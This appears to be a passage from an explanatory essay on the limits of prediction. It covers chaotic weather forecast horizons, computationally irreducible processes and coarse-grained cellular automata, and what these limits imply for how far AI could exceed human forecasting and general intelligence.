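The formula has no term for the speed of the computer. Cutting the computing time for a ten-day forecast from an hour to a minute delivers the same forecast 59 minutes earlier, but doesn't extend the horizon. More computing power can help indirectly, by letting forecasters use a finer grid or simulate more possible futures. Forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade since around 1980, partly because of bigger computers and partly because of satellites.

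In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained why better measurements should help less than this formula suggests. The formula uses one doubling time for errors of every size, but errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. A mistake about a single thundercloud can double in about an hour, then spread to the surrounding weather. Finer measurements therefore remove only the errors that would have grown fastest.

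A simple calculation shows the effect. In a common model of turbulence, each time the size of a feature halves, the time its errors take to spread to features twice as large falls to about 63% of what it was. Suppose the last and largest of these stages takes 5 days. Then the whole series is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

Forecasters who measured features 32 times smaller than the largest ones could predict about 12.2 days ahead, and no further improvement could add more than 1.3 days. Lorenz himself estimated that clouds could be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used modern weather models to estimate that a tenfold reduction in initial errors would add up to 5 days, instead of 6.6.

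In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the usual limit of about two weeks on useful weather forecasts. They adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecasts best matched what had happened, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But this method requires knowing the weather in advance. The same starting conditions improved another learned model's forecasts much less, so part of the adjustment must have corrected for GraphCast's own flaws. Tobias Selz and George Craig had found in 2023 that tiny errors grew far too slowly in a learned model, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

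### Processes without a shortcut

Someone who knows a system's starting point and rules exactly may still have no quick way to predict it. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that working out the state after n steps takes about as much computing as going through all n steps. By contrast, a short formula gives the time a glass takes to fall.

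Wolfram's examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under one of them, a cell turns black if it or either neighbour was black. A single black cell then becomes a band that grows by one cell on each side at every step, so it is easy to predict that the band will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps.

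Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, by contrast, can carry out any computation that a computer can if it is given the right starting row. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would therefore speed up every computation, but mathematicians have proved that some computations have no large shortcut.

A predictor can't skip steps in an irreducible process, but it may be able to compute them faster than they happen. If a cellular automaton updated once a second, an ordinary computer could run far ahead of it. A computer can't do this for every molecule in a bacterium, because the molecules collide far faster than it can calculate the collisions, so a simulation must leave out detail to outrun the bacterium.

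In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that leaving out detail can work even for an irreducible process. They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with one larger cell, and searched for a new rule for the larger cells that satisfied the matching condition from Rosen's scheme. Under this condition, running the old rule and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping them first and then running the new rule.

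For example, under one rule a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous step. Suppose the cells are grouped in pairs, and a pair counts as black if both its cells are black. After two steps, a pair is black exactly when it and both neighbouring pairs were black at the start. The pairs therefore follow the same rule as the cells, but one step for the pairs replaces two for the cells. Simulating the pairs involves half as many units and half as many steps, so it needs a quarter of the computing.

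Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including rule 110, using blocks of at most four cells. A process can therefore be predictable at a coarse level even if the only way to get its details is to simulate every step. However, a coarse description may leave out what someone wants to know, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found no such description for rule 30, whose patterns look random.

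Forecasters use the same idea when they predict whether a whole week will be warmer than usual instead of predicting each day's weather. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes ECMWF's experimental learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. Even averages are difficult to predict at that range, which ECMWF calls very challenging in its evaluation of its 2025 forecasts.

### How much room is there above human ability?

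The AI researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that limits on prediction are also limits on intelligence. An early draft of Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence's view that extra computing power stops helping once uncertainty dominates. Sotala agrees that the limits are real but says people may be nowhere near them.

Sotala's main evidence comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Greece leaving the European Union by a certain date. The best of them, called *superforecasters*, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. After the first year, their average error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. Sotala adds that people's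 mental simulations usually contain about three causes and six steps, while a computer model can have thousands of variables.

The superforecasters' success is good evidence that most people predict less well than they could, but it isn't evidence that speed improves prediction. Sotala describes their analysis as slow and effortful, and he thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other people. They seem to have chosen the right factors and weighed them carefully. They are also human, so their results can't show how well a machine could predict.

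*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also reports that forecasts of political events three to five years ahead are little better than chance, which suggests that there is less room for improvement in some areas. The paper's early draft said that limits on prediction hardly seem to restrict AI in practice, but the revised version says only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

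Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on the limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects that even an extremely capable AI could generally predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now. He also points out that cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Richens and colleagues similarly infer that an agent can't learn about its world faster than it can interact with it.

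The effect of slow experiments is easy to calculate. If a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, and an AI does everything else F times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/F).

Suppose a laboratory spends 10% of its time waiting for cells to grow and the rest thinking. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as the staff would make the work about 9 times as fast, and no AI could make it more than 10 times as fast without reducing the waiting. Amodei still expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because he thinks that many very capable researchers could make important discoveries much more often.

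An accurate simulated cell would save researchers some waiting by replacing experiments, but the simulation of JCVI-syn3A currently runs slower than the cell itself. Much of what went into the simulation also came from experiments. An AI that chose its experiments well could learn more from each, so learning efficiently might save more time than simulating quickly.

Sotala and Amodei disagree less than they appear to. Amodei's claim about chaotic systems follows from the horizon formula, in which each equal extension of a forecast requires multiplying the precision of the measurements by the same factor. The tournament questions Sotala cites were about politics and economics, where nobody knows how close people are to the limit of prediction. Sotala and Amodei still disagree about how many important problems resemble predicting the weather three weeks ahead and how many resemble the tournament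 questions.

An agent can also succeed by preparing for events it can't predict. No one can forecast in September which day the first winter storm will arrive, but a homeowner can mend the roof anyway. A very capable agent might therefore be much better than people at preparing for storms and only slightly better at forecasting them.

### Narrow forecasters and general people

GraphCast forecasts the weather very well, and thousands of times faster than the weather unfolds, but it can't do simple unrelated tasks such as playing noughts and crosses. Predicting one process quickly and accurately is therefore not sufficient for general intelligence.

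Learned forecasters are becoming broader, though. AIFS now covers waves and snow. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, was first trained on atmospheric data and then adapted to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone paths.

A program that combined Aurora, AlphaFold and a thousand similar models could answer an enormous range of questions about the physical world. But something would still have to decide which question to ask, choose the right model, and turn the answer into an action. The program also couldn't predict a process that none of its models covered. Broad prediction helps an agent to be general, but the agent needs these other abilities too.

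People have general intelligence even though nobody can simulate a bacterium in their head, which is evidence that general intelligence doesn't require such simulations. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive. A baker only needs to know that dough takes about an hour to double in a warm kitchen and longer in a cold one. A simulation of yeast that was as slow, relative to the real cells, as the one of JCVI-syn3A would take more than three days to simulate an hour's rise.

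This is strong evidence that a general agent needn't be able to simulate every important process faster than it happens. The baker still predicts when the dough will be ready, so her case isn't evidence that a general agent can do without prediction. She may also benefit from fast simulation when she checks a weather forecast before setting up her market stall, but people had general intelligence long before they had weather forecasts.

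A more careful defender of prediction would say that generality needs many adequate models rather than one fast one. A model is adequate for a decision if it predicts far enough ahead, is accurate enough to identify the better action, and produces its answer in time. The simulation of yeast contains far more biology than the baker's rule, but only the rule is adequate for baking.

This version of the view fits the evidence much better, but it makes speed less important once a model can meet the deadline. Having an adequate model for each new situation is harder. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result suggests that even complicated processes often have simple descriptions, but the two researchers had to search for them, and running a simulation faster doesn't show which variables to keep.

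An agent also has to notice when its model no longer fits the situation. Sotala recounts a case from the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, the room was too hot, and the fire was too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and the floor then collapsed into the burning basement. He couldn't have simulated the basement fire at any speed, because he hadn't suspected that the house had a basement, but he knew enough about kitchen fires to tell that this was something else.
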